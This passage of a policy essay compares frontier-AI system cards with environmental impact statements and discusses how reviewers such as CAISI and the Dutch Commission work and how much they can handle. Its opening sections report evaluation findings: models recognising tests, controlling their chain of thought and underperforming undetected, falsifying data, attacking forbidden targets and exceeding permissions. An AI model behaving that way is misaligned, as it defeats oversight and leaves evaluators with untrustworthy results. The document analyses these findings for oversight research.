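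Accidents influenced the September cards more visibly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave Astra very hard hacking problems and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. Anthropic added scenarios in which a model can't finish its task without escaping its test environment, and raised its risk rating because of incidents. Neither company cites a legal duty to report as a reason for these changes.

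### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may well act differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, and developers have no sure way of detecting this. They usually search the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested.

When OpenAI replayed programming tasks, remarks about being tested appeared in 9.6% of cases for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original, real conversations. To see whether this explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI removed every task in which either model had made such a remark. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement didn't come only from those tasks.

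Developers mainly tell whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, which can't reveal suspicions the model doesn't write down. This method is becoming less reliable. Astra often writes shorter chains of thought than Sol, and OpenAI found that Astra can control their content much better. Astra could also underperform on a test without being noticed when OpenAI told it to, though the experiment didn't measure whether it would do so on its own initiative.

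Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, about 200 times less often than Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Yet Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. A reader who saw only the falsification rate would draw a much more confident conclusion than Apollo did.

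Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. It often considered whether the environment was fake, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation.

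The result is less alarming if Astra attacked only because it detected that everything was simulated. But the institute points out that other companies' models have mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation and then exceeded their permissions. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published the card. For now, a reviewer should treat the 12% as a reason for caution, not as a forecast of how often Astra will attack someone.

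More realistic tests would help. OpenAI measured realism by having another model pick the genuine continuation of a task from a pair, one genuine and one simulated. The model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; with a perfect simulation, it would do so 50% of the time. Most tests in system cards come with no such figure, though a law or reporting standard could easily require one.

### Tests that become too easy

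A benchmark saturates when the best models score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them or show how far they exceed a danger level. This can happen within months. ExploitBench, introduced in 2026, tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. By September, Astra had scored 100% on it, compared with 78.5% for Sol, according to The Next Web (2026).

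OpenAI thinks two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It has already dropped two older tests of whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack a model. Anthropic no longer runs many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have beaten the best human scores.

Retiring a useless test is sensible, but it breaks the series of scores that would show whether models are getting more dangerous. Updating a test can also break the series. When Anthropic revised its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic is probably right that the differences aren't meaningful, and it helped readers by reporting both sets of scores. OpenAI similarly reported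 scores on two retired biology tests one last time.

Saturation also gives a developer a reason to set aside an unwelcome result. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Both are real flaws, but Anthropic could have foreseen the second before running the test, and a threshold is of little use if reaching it only leads the developer to doubt the test. Developers could avoid the suspicion that they are dismissing unwelcome results by stating beforehand which results they would act on.

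As automated tests become less informative, assessments depend more on the judgement of staff and invited experts, and on how the company words its thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its assessment process was "breaking down". In a later review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, he criticised a change to the higher weapons threshold. A model previously reached this threshold if it could significantly help people to develop new weapons, but now it must be able to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card and a revision in its policy document.

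Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to reach, and "revision" is the more accurate word. The September finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold depends on the new wording. The specialists found that the model saved experts meaningful time but couldn't replace the best of them, so Anthropic would have had a much harder decision under the older definition.

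## What makes impact statements better or worse

Whoever writes an impact statement usually wants the project to go ahead, and a thorough statement can give opponents information to use against it. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, think several of the field's oldest problems persist for this reason. Many developers see the assessment as a hurdle and put it off until funding and approval look likely, to avoid paying for a study of a project that may never happen. By then they have already chosen the design. Better assessments require pressure from outside the project.

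Leonard Ortolano's *Controls on project proponents and environmental impact assessment effectiveness* (1993) describes six pressures, or controls, that can lead project proponents to produce better assessments: procedural rules, courts, a central body that appraises assessments, lenders' conditions, professional standards, and direct pressure from citizens or other agencies. His evidence is cases from several countries, which can show how a control works but not how much it improves quality. Frontier AI has procedural rules and plenty of public pressure, but only weak versions of the other four controls.

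### Rules

Rules specify what the author must write and when. They can improve a document's contents, as the detailed appendices in South Africa's 2014 rules seem to have done, but they are not enough by themselves. The Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos had an assessment law with language similar to NEPA's, and Ortolano concludes from that experience that rules without any other control lead at most to token compliance. When the country's environmental agency tried to influence decisions that had belonged to the development ministries, they obstructed the whole programme. In Kenya, because of similar resistance, the environmental unit could promote assessments only for private industrial projects unconnected to the ministries.

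Rules also do little if whoever would have to write the impact statement decides whether they apply. In Australia, the minister proposing a project decided whether it needed a federal impact statement. Between 1975 and 1985, ministers called for fewer than ten a year, or 4% of the proposals considered significant, according to research that Ortolano and Shepherd cite. In Brazil, officials gave in to political pressure and exempted a highway to Rio de Janeiro's airport, partly so it could open in time for a United Nations conference on the environment.

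The EU and three American states now have procedural rules for frontier AI. California's law lets the developer's own framework define when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, which gives the developer a choice rather like the Australian minister's.

### Courts

A court can stop a project until the author corrects the statement. Ortolano credits American courts for the high level of compliance with procedure. In New South Wales, Australia, courts could also enforce the statement's contents. The final statement became a legal document, and citizens could sue a developer who didn't carry out the mitigation it had agreed to.

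There is less evidence that lawsuits improve the analysis. Cashmore and colleagues suggest this is partly because judges treated NEPA as a procedural law, which helped turn researchers' attention to procedure as well.

Lawsuits can also make statements worse. In her covering letter to the Council on Environmental Quality's 1997 study of NEPA's first 25 years, the council's chair put part of the blame on agencies that consult people only after in effect making a decision. Those people feel ignored and oppose the project, even if it is a good one. The agency may then try to write a "litigation-proof" document, which costs more and takes longer but isn't necessarily better. The study rests on what participants said, not on a comparison of documents.

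The blog post *High litigation rates for energy projects* (2023) quotes research by Bennon and Wilson, who give "litigation proofing" as a reason contentious studies run to thousands of pages despite recommended page limits. Bennon and Wilson also say that courts defer to agencies on matters of substance. The blogger disagrees, recalling judges who ruled on technical questions such as an agency's air-quality model.

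Even an agency that expects to win in court has a reason to add pages to its impact statement. IFP, a think tank that wants to change what courts do when they find a violation, reports in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* that agencies win about 80% of cases about full impact statements. But when an agency wins, the final ruling still typically comes nearly two years after it approved the project, so a few hundred extra pages are worth writing if they prevent that wait.

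The best figures on how often this happens come from Ruple and Race's *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020). They reviewed government data on 1,499 cases from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged only about one NEPA decision in 450. This estimate depends on a rough count of 51,000 decisions a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) puts the number of federal actions subject to the law at over 100,000 a year, which would roughly halve the estimated rate of challenges.

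But most of those decisions involve little paperwork, and a full impact statement is much more likely to be challenged in court. Courts ruled on the adequacy of final statements 16 times for every 100 that agencies produced. Between 2005 and 2013, judges found about 7% of final statements inadequate. The legal risk is high enough to affect how officials write, though the number of new NEPA lawsuits fell by 30% over the whole period.

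Ruple and Race also report that agencies that spent longer on their statements faced fewer lawsuits. For each of eight agencies, they divided its share of the lawsuits about impact statements by its share of the statements. A ratio of 1 means that opponents sued the agency in proportion to the number of statements it produced.

| Agency | Median years to complete a statement | Litigation ratio |
|---|---|---|
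| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Department of Energy | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Forest Service | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Department of Defense (without the Corps) | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 6.9 | 0.3 |

The result is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and it depends on the last two rows. Among the other six agencies, the slower ones tended to have slightly higher ratios. The comparison also doesn't show that an individual statement is safer when its author takes longer. The Forest Service has to balance logging against endangered species, and some of the people it disappoints will sue however long it spends on a statement. Ruple and Race use the result to argue against strict deadlines like those Congress adopted in 2023. The result is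 a reason for caution about deadlines, but it is not strong evidence that extra time makes a statement better.

Courts have much less control over AI model reports. In California only the attorney general can sue over an inadequate report, so a researcher or a worried customer can't sue as the Alaska pipeline's opponents did. The risk of a lawsuit encourages federal agencies to put everything in, because they lose NEPA cases by leaving something out, but it could encourage AI companies to leave things out, because a company's own report could show in court that it knew of a danger. To get frank reports, a legislature may have to protect companies from some of the consequences of writing down what they know.

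### Central evaluation and lenders' conditions

A central evaluator reads assessments and tells the decision-maker whether they are good enough. Authors who know that a competent person will read the whole document have a reason to fix it first. The evaluator's power varies a lot. The Dutch commission can only advise. According to Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), Ontario's Environmental Assessment Board decided the cases it heard unless the provincial cabinet intervened. For some projects in Brazil, the federal licensing agency forms a team that helps set the assessment's scope and later judges the result, and the agency can refuse a licence.

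Ortolano thinks this control can work well, but warns that some systems apply it to only a small fraction of major projects. The EPA rated draft American impact statements for almost 47 years, but its low ratings didn't produce steady improvement, perhaps because an agency with a low rating could usually go ahead anyway.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to being a central evaluator of frontier AI, because it receives the full model reports and can act on them. No American law requires a government body to evaluate each report.

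The World Bank and national aid agencies often ask for an assessment before they fund a dam or a road, even in countries with no assessment law. This ought to be a powerful control, because the developer needs the money and the lender can refuse to provide it. Ortolano writes that its great potential "has not been fully realized", and Ortolano and Shepherd call the aid agencies' record in applying their own requirements spotty. A lender that wants to fund a project shares some of the developer's motives.

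That problem would be worse in AI, where investors profit if a model comes out early and sells well. Large customers are probably better placed than investors to set conditions. But a buyer can easily fail to enforce them, as Ontario did when it approved some suppliers of AI medical scribes even though they hadn't submitted the required assessments.

### Professional standards and the Quality Mark

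Professional standards affect the individuals who write the statement. A consultant who could lose a licence has a reason to refuse a client who asks for a favourable conclusion. China has licensed assessment practitioners since 1986, Flanders, in Belgium, has required certification since 1989, and South Africa requires registration. But Bond and colleagues found no agreement on what such standards should cover or how high to set them.

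Britain has no licensing system. In 2011 a professional body, the Institute of Environmental Management and Assessment (IEMA), introduced the EIA Quality Mark, a voluntary certificate for organisations, mostly consultancies. Applicants paid £2,200 to £2,750, then £1,100 to £1,650 a year.

IEMA checks both the company and its work. Assessors interview a senior manager at least every three years, and two to four less senior employees every year, about topics such as training and how the company chooses its teams. Each year a reviewer also picks one of the company's recent impact statements at random and marks it "pass", "concerns" or "fail" on a set of criteria. If the reviewer finds a problem, they examine a second statement. If that has the same problem, the company may have to write an improvement plan or leave the scheme.

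Companies must also help others learn by sending all their statements to a central library, which held more than 1,600 by 2016, and by publishing short articles or giving talks. In one of these articles, *The momentum to improve EIA*, the consultant Boyden (2012) reports that the European Commission wanted to improve quality through accreditation, outside review, better guidelines and compulsory scoping. He expected most of the improvement to come from practice, with help from good guidance.

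Membership grew from 38 organisations at the launch to 56 in summer 2016. By then members included 23 of Britain's 25 largest environmental consultancies, but IEMA could link its members to only about a third of the country's roughly 800 statements a year. The companies that most need checking may well be among those that never apply.

Bond and colleagues found some improvement in legal compliance and in how completely the statements covered their subjects. But reviewers saw no clear improvement in how well the statements explained the assessment's influence on the project's design, and a few areas got slightly worse. Bond and colleagues declined to conclude that the scheme had caused the improvements. The companies had volunteered, some had belonged to IEMA's previous register, and nobody had graded statements from comparable companies outside the scheme.

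IEMA also collected the data and earned the fees, and one of the three researchers worked there. The researchers acknowledge IEMA's financial interest but still argue that the scheme "is helping to deliver effective EIA", which goes further than their evidence.

The Quality Mark has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Reviewers grade a statement after the company has submitted it, so the grade can only help improve later statements. Reviewers also aren't specialists in every subject, so they can check that an author has justified a method for predicting air pollution, but often can't tell whether it was the right method.

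Membership grew by more than 8% a year after 2012, perhaps partly because the European Commission proposed that year that competent experts should prepare assessments. Bond and colleagues infer that companies saw the certificate as a likely way to prove their competence. An AI scheme might also attract more developers if they expected a legal duty to come later.

Frontier AI has no licensed profession of model assessors. Early reporting standards exist, such as STREAM, but a company that ignores them risks at most some damage to its reputation.

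### Public pressure

Ortolano's last control is pressure that citizens and agencies apply outside the formal process. He thinks it is uncommon but can be strong, and his examples come from Taiwan. Ortolano and Shepherd describe a Taiwanese case in which a proposed dam on the Liwu River would have destroyed a famous landscape. The assessment used a scoring system to put a number on the lost scenery, which opponents ridiculed. After a second, independent assessment and a new look at the dam's economics, the government dropped the project and made the area a national park.

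Pressure from outside any formal process may be the most active control on frontier AI. Google faced it over its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the federal government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a much stronger example. But such pressure depends on what people happen to notice, and it often comes after release. Authors also learn little from it unless someone explains what was wrong, which the government didn't do in Anthropic's case.

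### What people inside agencies say

The council's 1997 study included both critics and supporters of NEPA, chosen for their experience with it. Many federal officials who handled NEPA for their agencies said that colleagues still often saw the impact statement as a compliance task. Participants also complained about late consultation, documents too long and technical for many readers, and poor training, particularly for senior leaders.

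The study quotes the council's general counsel, Dinah Bear, on how agencies had responded to the law. They first resisted it strongly, then did the minimum needed to avoid lawsuits, and some finally made it a vital part of their decisions. Whether an agency reached that last stage seemed to depend largely on the commitment of individuals. This suggests that outside controls, such as the courts, can push an agency into minimal compliance but can't make it go further.

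The Department of Energy is the study's main example. James Watkins, an admiral who became energy secretary in 1989, found that his managers weren't getting complete and unbiased information from the assessment process. His policies made the senior officials who proposed a project personally responsible for the quality of its assessment. He later told Congress "thank God for NEPA", because it had helped him resist pressure to choose the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. Under his successor, Hazel O'Leary, a review of underground tanks of radioactive waste led to a modified plan that saved about $435 million.

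The council selected these success stories, and Watkins was praising his own reforms. But it costs little to make the person who wants a project answer for its assessment, and the practice is easy to copy. An AI company could require the executive in charge of a release to sign the model report and later explain any serious error in it.

At least some of the people who write impact statements want someone to check what happens afterwards. In a survey by Ensminger and McLean, which Ortolano and Shepherd cite, many specialists thought an important defect of NEPA was that it had no adequate way to make agencies carry out the mitigation in their statements. Boyden reports that British practitioners at a Quality Mark workshop were fairly keen on having statements describe the monitoring that would follow.

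### How many documents learning takes

The British record gives a rough idea of how many assessments AI developers might need to produce before quality improves. Most of the early improvement in graded quality came within about two years, or 400 to 500 statements if British developers were producing 200 to 250 a year. The number may have been higher, because the 179 statements in the wildlife study were about 9% of all those produced between 1988 and 1993, which implies an average of roughly 350 a year, or 700 in two years.

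Frontier developers publish far fewer reports. Between February and the start of September 2026, Anthropic published at least five system cards, for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1. That is a rate of eight or nine a year. If twelve companies each kept up that pace, they would produce about 100 reports a year and need four or five years to reach 400 to 500, or about seven to reach 700. Most companies release models less often, so it would take longer.

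How often the same people write a statement and find out what they got wrong probably matters more than the total number of statements. A property company that wrote one statement in 1989 would have learned little from another company's statement unless someone compared them. Judged by the total alone, AI developers would learn more slowly than British developers did, even though their models come out so quickly.

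AI developers do much better by that measure. The 56 members of the Quality Mark wrote at least a third of Britain's 800 or so statements a year, or about five each. Anthropic writes nearly twice as many as the average member, and each new report can reuse the tests and structure of the last. Five or six companies with experienced teams might therefore improve faster than hundreds of occasional authors.

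The Forest Service's record is the obvious evidence against the idea that practice improves impact statements. The agency produced about 63 final statements a year between 2001 and 2013, more than 800 in total, and still faced more NEPA lawsuits than any other agency. Its ratings from EPA had also been inconsistent. Lawsuits partly reflect how controversial a project is, and the Forest Service works in 43 states, so many of its authors may have written only a few statements each. An AI company can avoid this second problem by keeping its authors in one team. Even so, the Forest Service had little to show for writing more than 800 statements.

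Among organizations that wrote many assessments, those that clearly changed had strong opponents. In the late 1970s an environmental unit at Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, wrote assessments for dams that its engineers had already planned. The company's enormous projects met fierce resistance in the 1980s. By the early 1990s it had a vice-president for the environment, assessed projects while planning them, and let opponents take part in some decisions. The Army Corps of Engineers created environmental units in more than 35 offices during the 1970s and hired several hundred specialists. Some of them learned enough office politics to change or stop harmful projects.

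Ortolano and Shepherd use organisation theory to explain such changes, arguing that an organisation reacts when a requirement threatens its independence or survival. It may also react by avoiding the requirement or complying only on paper, as in Kenya and the Philippines. Practice alone doesn't determine how an organisation reacts.

Researchers who study organisational learning distinguish between single-loop learning, which fixes the project at hand, and double-loop learning, which changes the beliefs that shape later projects. Bond and colleagues write that a decision-maker who demands changes to an assessment could in theory prompt double-loop learning, but that researchers have very rarely observed it. An AI developer that adds a test after an accident has fixed a gap, but it has learned more if it also predicts, in its next report, a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

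## Government reviewers and their staff, skills and time

Outside pressure on developers works only if someone outside the company can tell a good assessment from a bad one. The US government has employed reviewers for environmental impact statements since the early 1970s, and a few governments now employ them for AI models. How much these reviewers can find depends on their skills, what the assessment's author lets them see, and whether they have days or months.

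### Three jobs a reviewer can do

A reviewer can check that a document is complete, judge its methods or repeat its tests. The times in this table are rough estimates for one frontier model.

| Task | Skill | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check completeness | Trained generalist | The document and a list of required contents | One or two days |
| Judge methods | Specialists in fields such as virology, hacking and statistics | Unredacted report, test questions, the model's full answers, staff to interview | Several staff-weeks |
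| Repeat tests | The same specialists, plus engineers who can run large tests | The model itself, including a version without safeguards, and computing power | Dozens of staff-weeks |

Checking whether an assessment is complete takes little time. The Manchester method allows a non-specialist three hours for a 50-page statement. At that pace, Anthropic's September system card, which is more than 200 pages, would take about a day and a half, so one person could check every major model report published in a year. That person would notice if a required section were missing, but not if the science in it were bad.

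Judging methods takes a specialist. OpenAI's system card reports fully on the biology test that Astra often refused to answer, giving the score with and without the refusals. But someone who knows the test has to decide whether it makes sense to count refusals as correct and whether 80% was the right threshold.

The specialist also needs more than the published document. GAO's auditors, for example, needed more to find the gap in the Bonneville fish forecast. Bond and colleagues note that government-run review systems typically assign a case to a team from several disciplines, and that voluntary schemes such as the Quality Mark can't afford such a team.

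In some fields, specialists have no accepted method to compare with the developer's. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out the measurements with developers. Khan accepts that much of the expertise exists only inside the companies. But she wants the government to publish the methods, have them validated independently and keep the final say over their content, so that a public body does not lend its authority to the industry's preferences.

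Repeating tests is the most demanding job, but in one respect it is easier when reviewing AI models than when reviewing environmental assessments. An ecologist who doubts a survey of breeding birds may have to wait until next spring to repeat it, whereas an AI reviewer with access to the model can run the same test hundreds of times, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Astra.

Developers often don't give outsiders that much time. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra. A reviewer who repeats only the developer's tests will miss any danger those tests don't cover.

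### The Environmental Protection Agency

EPA's reviewers have to comment on another agency's environmental impact statement within the public comment period, according to EPA's *Environmental Review and Permitting* (2025), a briefing paper for a change of administration. They also talk to the agency informally before that period opens, when the agency can change its analysis more easily. The paper doesn't give the number of reviewers, so we can't tell from it how much time each statement gets.

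EPA's caseload is much smaller than it was. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises official notices, lists an oil and gas statement that EPA filed in 2025 under the number 20250173. If the numbering restarts every January, agencies filed at least 173 drafts, final statements and supplements that year. EPA graded 1,378 drafts in its first thirteen months of grading. The comparison is loose because the two figures count different things and the first rests on one filing number. It still suggests that reviewers now have more time for each document, unless EPA has cut its reviewing staff just as sharply.

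In June 2026, EPA issued a memorandum limiting its reviewers' letters to subjects closely tied to the agency's legal authority and expertise (EPA, 2026). The agency complained that earlier letters had strayed into other subjects and delayed projects for years. In one of its examples, a sixteen-page letter about a coal mine discussed climate change and noise.

This complaint has some merit, since a reviewer with limited time should concentrate on what they know best. But pollution specialists may notice a serious gap in another part of the statement, and the memorandum discourages them from mentioning it. The memorandum also shows how easily a government can change what its own reviewers look at. Congress could reduce that danger for AI by listing the subjects of a review in the law.

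The same announcement describes EPA as an adviser, not the final decision-maker, but acknowledges that its letters can influence decisions. It cites a six-page letter about a military installation and adds that the project was "never completed", but gives no evidence that the letter contributed to that outcome. An adviser's letter can still influence decisions because it is public and opponents can quote it in court.

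The firmer evidence suggests that EPA had less influence. Its grades didn't steadily improve the drafts. In the case where EPA correctly predicted an effect that the Army Corps denied, EPA had the skill to find the mistake but lacked the power to make the Corps fix it.

### The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment

The Dutch Commission (Commissie mer) also only advises, but reviewing assessments is its main job. For each case it forms a working group of outside experts, with a member of its staff as secretary. *Leren en innoveren milieueffectrapportage* (2026), the Commission's February paper on its future, describes its task as testing whether the research is correct, relevant and complete, and whether the alternatives are realistic. The Commission leaves the decision to the public authority in charge.

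The Commission issued 155 advisory reports in 2025, using 168 experts, according to Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag milieueffectrapportage 2025* (2026). Of these, 56 advised authorities on scoping before the statement was written, and 68 were first reviews of finished statements. Only six of the 68 statements (9%) had all the essential information. The others most often lacked information on nature, water, noise, health or landscape. The Commission also reviewed 17 statements that had been revised after an earlier review, and only three of them now had enough information.

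These are bad results for a country that has had expert review for almost forty years. They aren't a national failure rate, because not every Dutch assessment goes to the Commission (government reply to parliament, published by Omgevingsweb, 2026). They also can't be compared with the 71% of European reports that passed in the 1990s, because the Manchester graders asked whether a report was satisfactory overall, while the Commission asks whether anything essential is missing.

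A team of specialists will nearly always find something missing, and part of the 91% may reflect reviewers who ask for too much. In its February paper, the Commission considers where it might be asking for too much or too little, and suggests that its advice should move from "nice to know" to "need to know". An AI reviewer would also be tempted to ask for too much, since there is always another test to run.

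Early advice seems to work better. In 2025 the Commission reviewed eight draft statements, and it had given scoping advice on six of them. In five of those six, the authors had clearly followed at least part of the advice. Six cases are very few, and the Commission was judging its own influence. Still, authors can act on advice about what to study much more easily before they do the studies. A reviewer of AI models could comment on a developer's test plan while the model was still in training, which would take far less time than repeating the tests afterwards.

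These figures don't show whether the advice changed a decision. The largest review of 2025 covered a national programme to find land for the armed forces. The secretary who coordinated it thought the defence ministry had really used its statement to compare options, but she said this goes less well in some other national cases because of political sensitivities. National and provincial authorities have for years asked for voluntary advice more often than the law obliged them to, so they presumably benefit from it, even if the benefit is sometimes only protection from criticism.

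Commissie mer's *Financieel jaarverslag 2025* (2026) puts the cost of domestic reviews at just over €4.9 million, or about €32,000 per report. The Commission covers this with fees for each case. The review of the armed forces' programme, which Commissie mer describes as thirteen statements in one, needed four secretaries and cost €269,066. The Commission employs 56 people in total, equivalent to about 45 full-time staff, but some of them work abroad or for a separate body that advises on nature reserves.

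The caseload also varies a lot, from 113 reports in 2022 to 155 in both 2024 and 2025. A pool of outside experts helps because the Commission can call on more of them in a busy year without paying them in a quiet one. But Commissie mer admits that when there are many cases, its permanent staff have less time for other work, including the training and shared data that might lead to better statements.

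### CAISI and its British and European counterparts

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small for it to assess models reliably and systematically. The budget is two to three times what the Dutch Commission spends on domestic reviews, but the Dutch reviewers only read documents, while CAISI has to test the models. Third Way wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have provided about that much.

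Third Way gives no figure for CAISI's staff, and it is hard to infer one from a budget. If each reviewer costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, 25 reviewers would take up half of the $15 million. The rest would have to cover computing, secure buildings and all of CAISI's other work, such as writing standards.

By May 2026 CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece by Hatheway (2026). Hatheway thinks the tests may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and its tests mostly concern national security. The number of agreements doesn't show how many models CAISI has tested or how long it spent on each. No federal law sets a minimum testing period, so CAISI has as long as the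 developer allows.

More money would solve only some of CAISI's problems. Khan expects hiring to be the main difficulty, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Most of the people who can evaluate a frontier model already work for the companies that build them, according to Hatheway, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. Khan points out that the special hiring powers OpenAI proposes for CAISI would speed up recruitment but not close the gap with industry pay, which neither writer quantifies.

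Hiring from the developers also creates conflicts of interest. Someone who has just left OpenAI may own its shares or hope to return, and may be just as biased about a rival such as Anthropic. Khan wants rules on when former employees must stand aside, along with waiting periods when people move between a company and the government. These rules are sensible, but with so few developers to hire from, they can exclude a large share of the reviewers at once. If five of 25 reviewers came from one company and couldn't review its models for a year, a fifth of the staff would be unavailable for any model it released that year.

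For the same reason, CAISI couldn't easily copy the Dutch pool of outside experts. Many of the best candidates work for a competitor of the company under review. As reviewers, they would see that company's trade secrets and might profit from delaying its model. University researchers and retired engineers could fill some places. Biologists are easier to find outside AI companies than people who understand how a frontier model's safeguards work.

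A government reviewer has some information that a company lacks. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and where they are stuck. Third Way expects CAISI to get this information more easily than a private auditor would. Khan is less optimistic, because the security clearances and the channels for sharing data between agencies don't yet exist in usable form.

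The European AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. In 2024 the European Commission planned to give it more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The office has many other duties under the AI Act, and it has no guaranteed time to read a model report before release.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no power over releases, but it repeats tests and designs new ones. The British government gave the institute's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023. Neither this figure nor the planned size of the European office shows what either body can do now. To set a realistic deadline, a legislature would need to know how many people at each body can examine a model and how many other models they already have to handle.

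### A capacity calculation

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and don't describe CAISI or any other real body. The load on a reviewing body is the work it receives divided by the work it can do:

load = (releases per year × staff-weeks per review) ÷ (reviewers × working weeks per year)

Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a full review, with repeated tests, takes 40 staff-weeks. Reviewing all 30 models would take 30 × 40 = 1,200 staff-weeks a year. A review body with 25 reviewers who each work 46 weeks a year has 25 × 46 = 1,150 staff-weeks available, so the reviews would require about 104% of its capacity.

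A 4% shortfall puts the body 50 staff-weeks further behind every year, which is two weeks' work for all 25 reviewers. After two years, a new model would wait about four weeks before anyone began to review it, nearly as long as the 30 days that Hassabis proposes for the whole review.

| Case | Work (staff-weeks) | Capacity (staff-weeks) | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,200 | 1,150 | 104% |
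| Twice as many reviewers (50) | 1,200 | 2,300 | 52% |
| Review only 12 major releases | 480 | 1,150 | 42% |
| Full review of 12 major releases, five staff-weeks for each of the other 18 | 570 | 1,150 | 50% |
| Starting case, but with 45 releases | 1,800 | 1,150 | 157% |

The last row is plausible because five developers would produce 45 releases a year if each matched Anthropic's recent pace of up to nine. The starting case also assumes that reviewers only review. Khan lists other jobs that OpenAI's plan would also give CAISI, such as certifying private assessors and measuring recursive self-improvement. If these took a fifth of the reviewers' time, capacity would fall to 920 staff-weeks and the load would rise to 130%.

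Doubling the staff and reviewing only major releases both cut the load to about half, but doubling the staff helps more when several major models arrive together. A review needs ten people to finish 40 staff-weeks of work within four weeks, so a body with 25 reviewers can run only two reviews at once. If a third developer had released a flagship model alongside Anthropic and OpenAI in early September 2026, its review would have run late, even if the body handled only major releases and had spare time over the year. With 50 reviewers, the body could run five reviews at once, one for each developer.

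The formula also treats reviewers as interchangeable, but they have different skills. If every review needs ten weeks from a biosecurity specialist, 30 reviews need 300 weeks, and five specialists can supply only 230. Hiring 25 software engineers would bring the load in the table down to 52%, but the biology reviews would be as late as before.

Doubling the staff would be affordable if Congress provided $100 million a year. Fifty reviewers at $300,000 each would cost $15 million, all of CAISI's present budget. Recruiting them would probably take longer than securing the money, and the existing reviewers would have to spend part of their time training them.

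Reviews limited to major releases can start at once, but someone has to decide which releases count as major. Size alone is a bad test because a company can make an existing model more dangerous by loosening its filters. It would be safer to give every release a short review of its methods and fully review only those that look risky. In this example, that would take only 90 more staff-weeks a year. OpenAI's plan would allow this because it calls for clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation.

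### What happens when the reviewer misses the deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend further safeguards but couldn't block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. The law would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it because of a shortage of staff, hardware or anything else, developers "should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

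Khan calls this the crux of the document. Under the deadline rule, the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because a model can be released if CAISI is too overloaded to finish its review in time. A cautious system would instead hold the model until someone had reviewed it. The rule also gives developers who dislike oversight a reason to lobby against CAISI's budget. In the starting case above, where the queue grows every year, models would eventually be released routinely without a finished review, although the evaluation would still be nominally mandatory.

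OpenAI's plan would partly address this by delaying the requirement until CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". But the plan doesn't specify who decides when CAISI has reached that point, and a body with enough reviewers in its first year could easily fall behind when developers sped up.

The harm from a missed deadline depends on the reviewer's other powers. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI can't stop a release even if it finishes on time, so the public mainly loses information. That loss matters because a company would find it awkward to publish a finding that its model is dangerous and release the model anyway. Under a licensing system such as the one Third Way proposes, letting a release go ahead when the review is late would be far more serious, because a model that would have failed could go on sale before testing was finished.

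If a model must instead wait until the review is complete, the government can block it indefinitely by doing nothing. An administration that disliked a company could leave its model unreviewed and never have to explain why. Developers have good reason to worry about this after what happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Even delays in good faith would be expensive, since a frontier model may be superseded within months.

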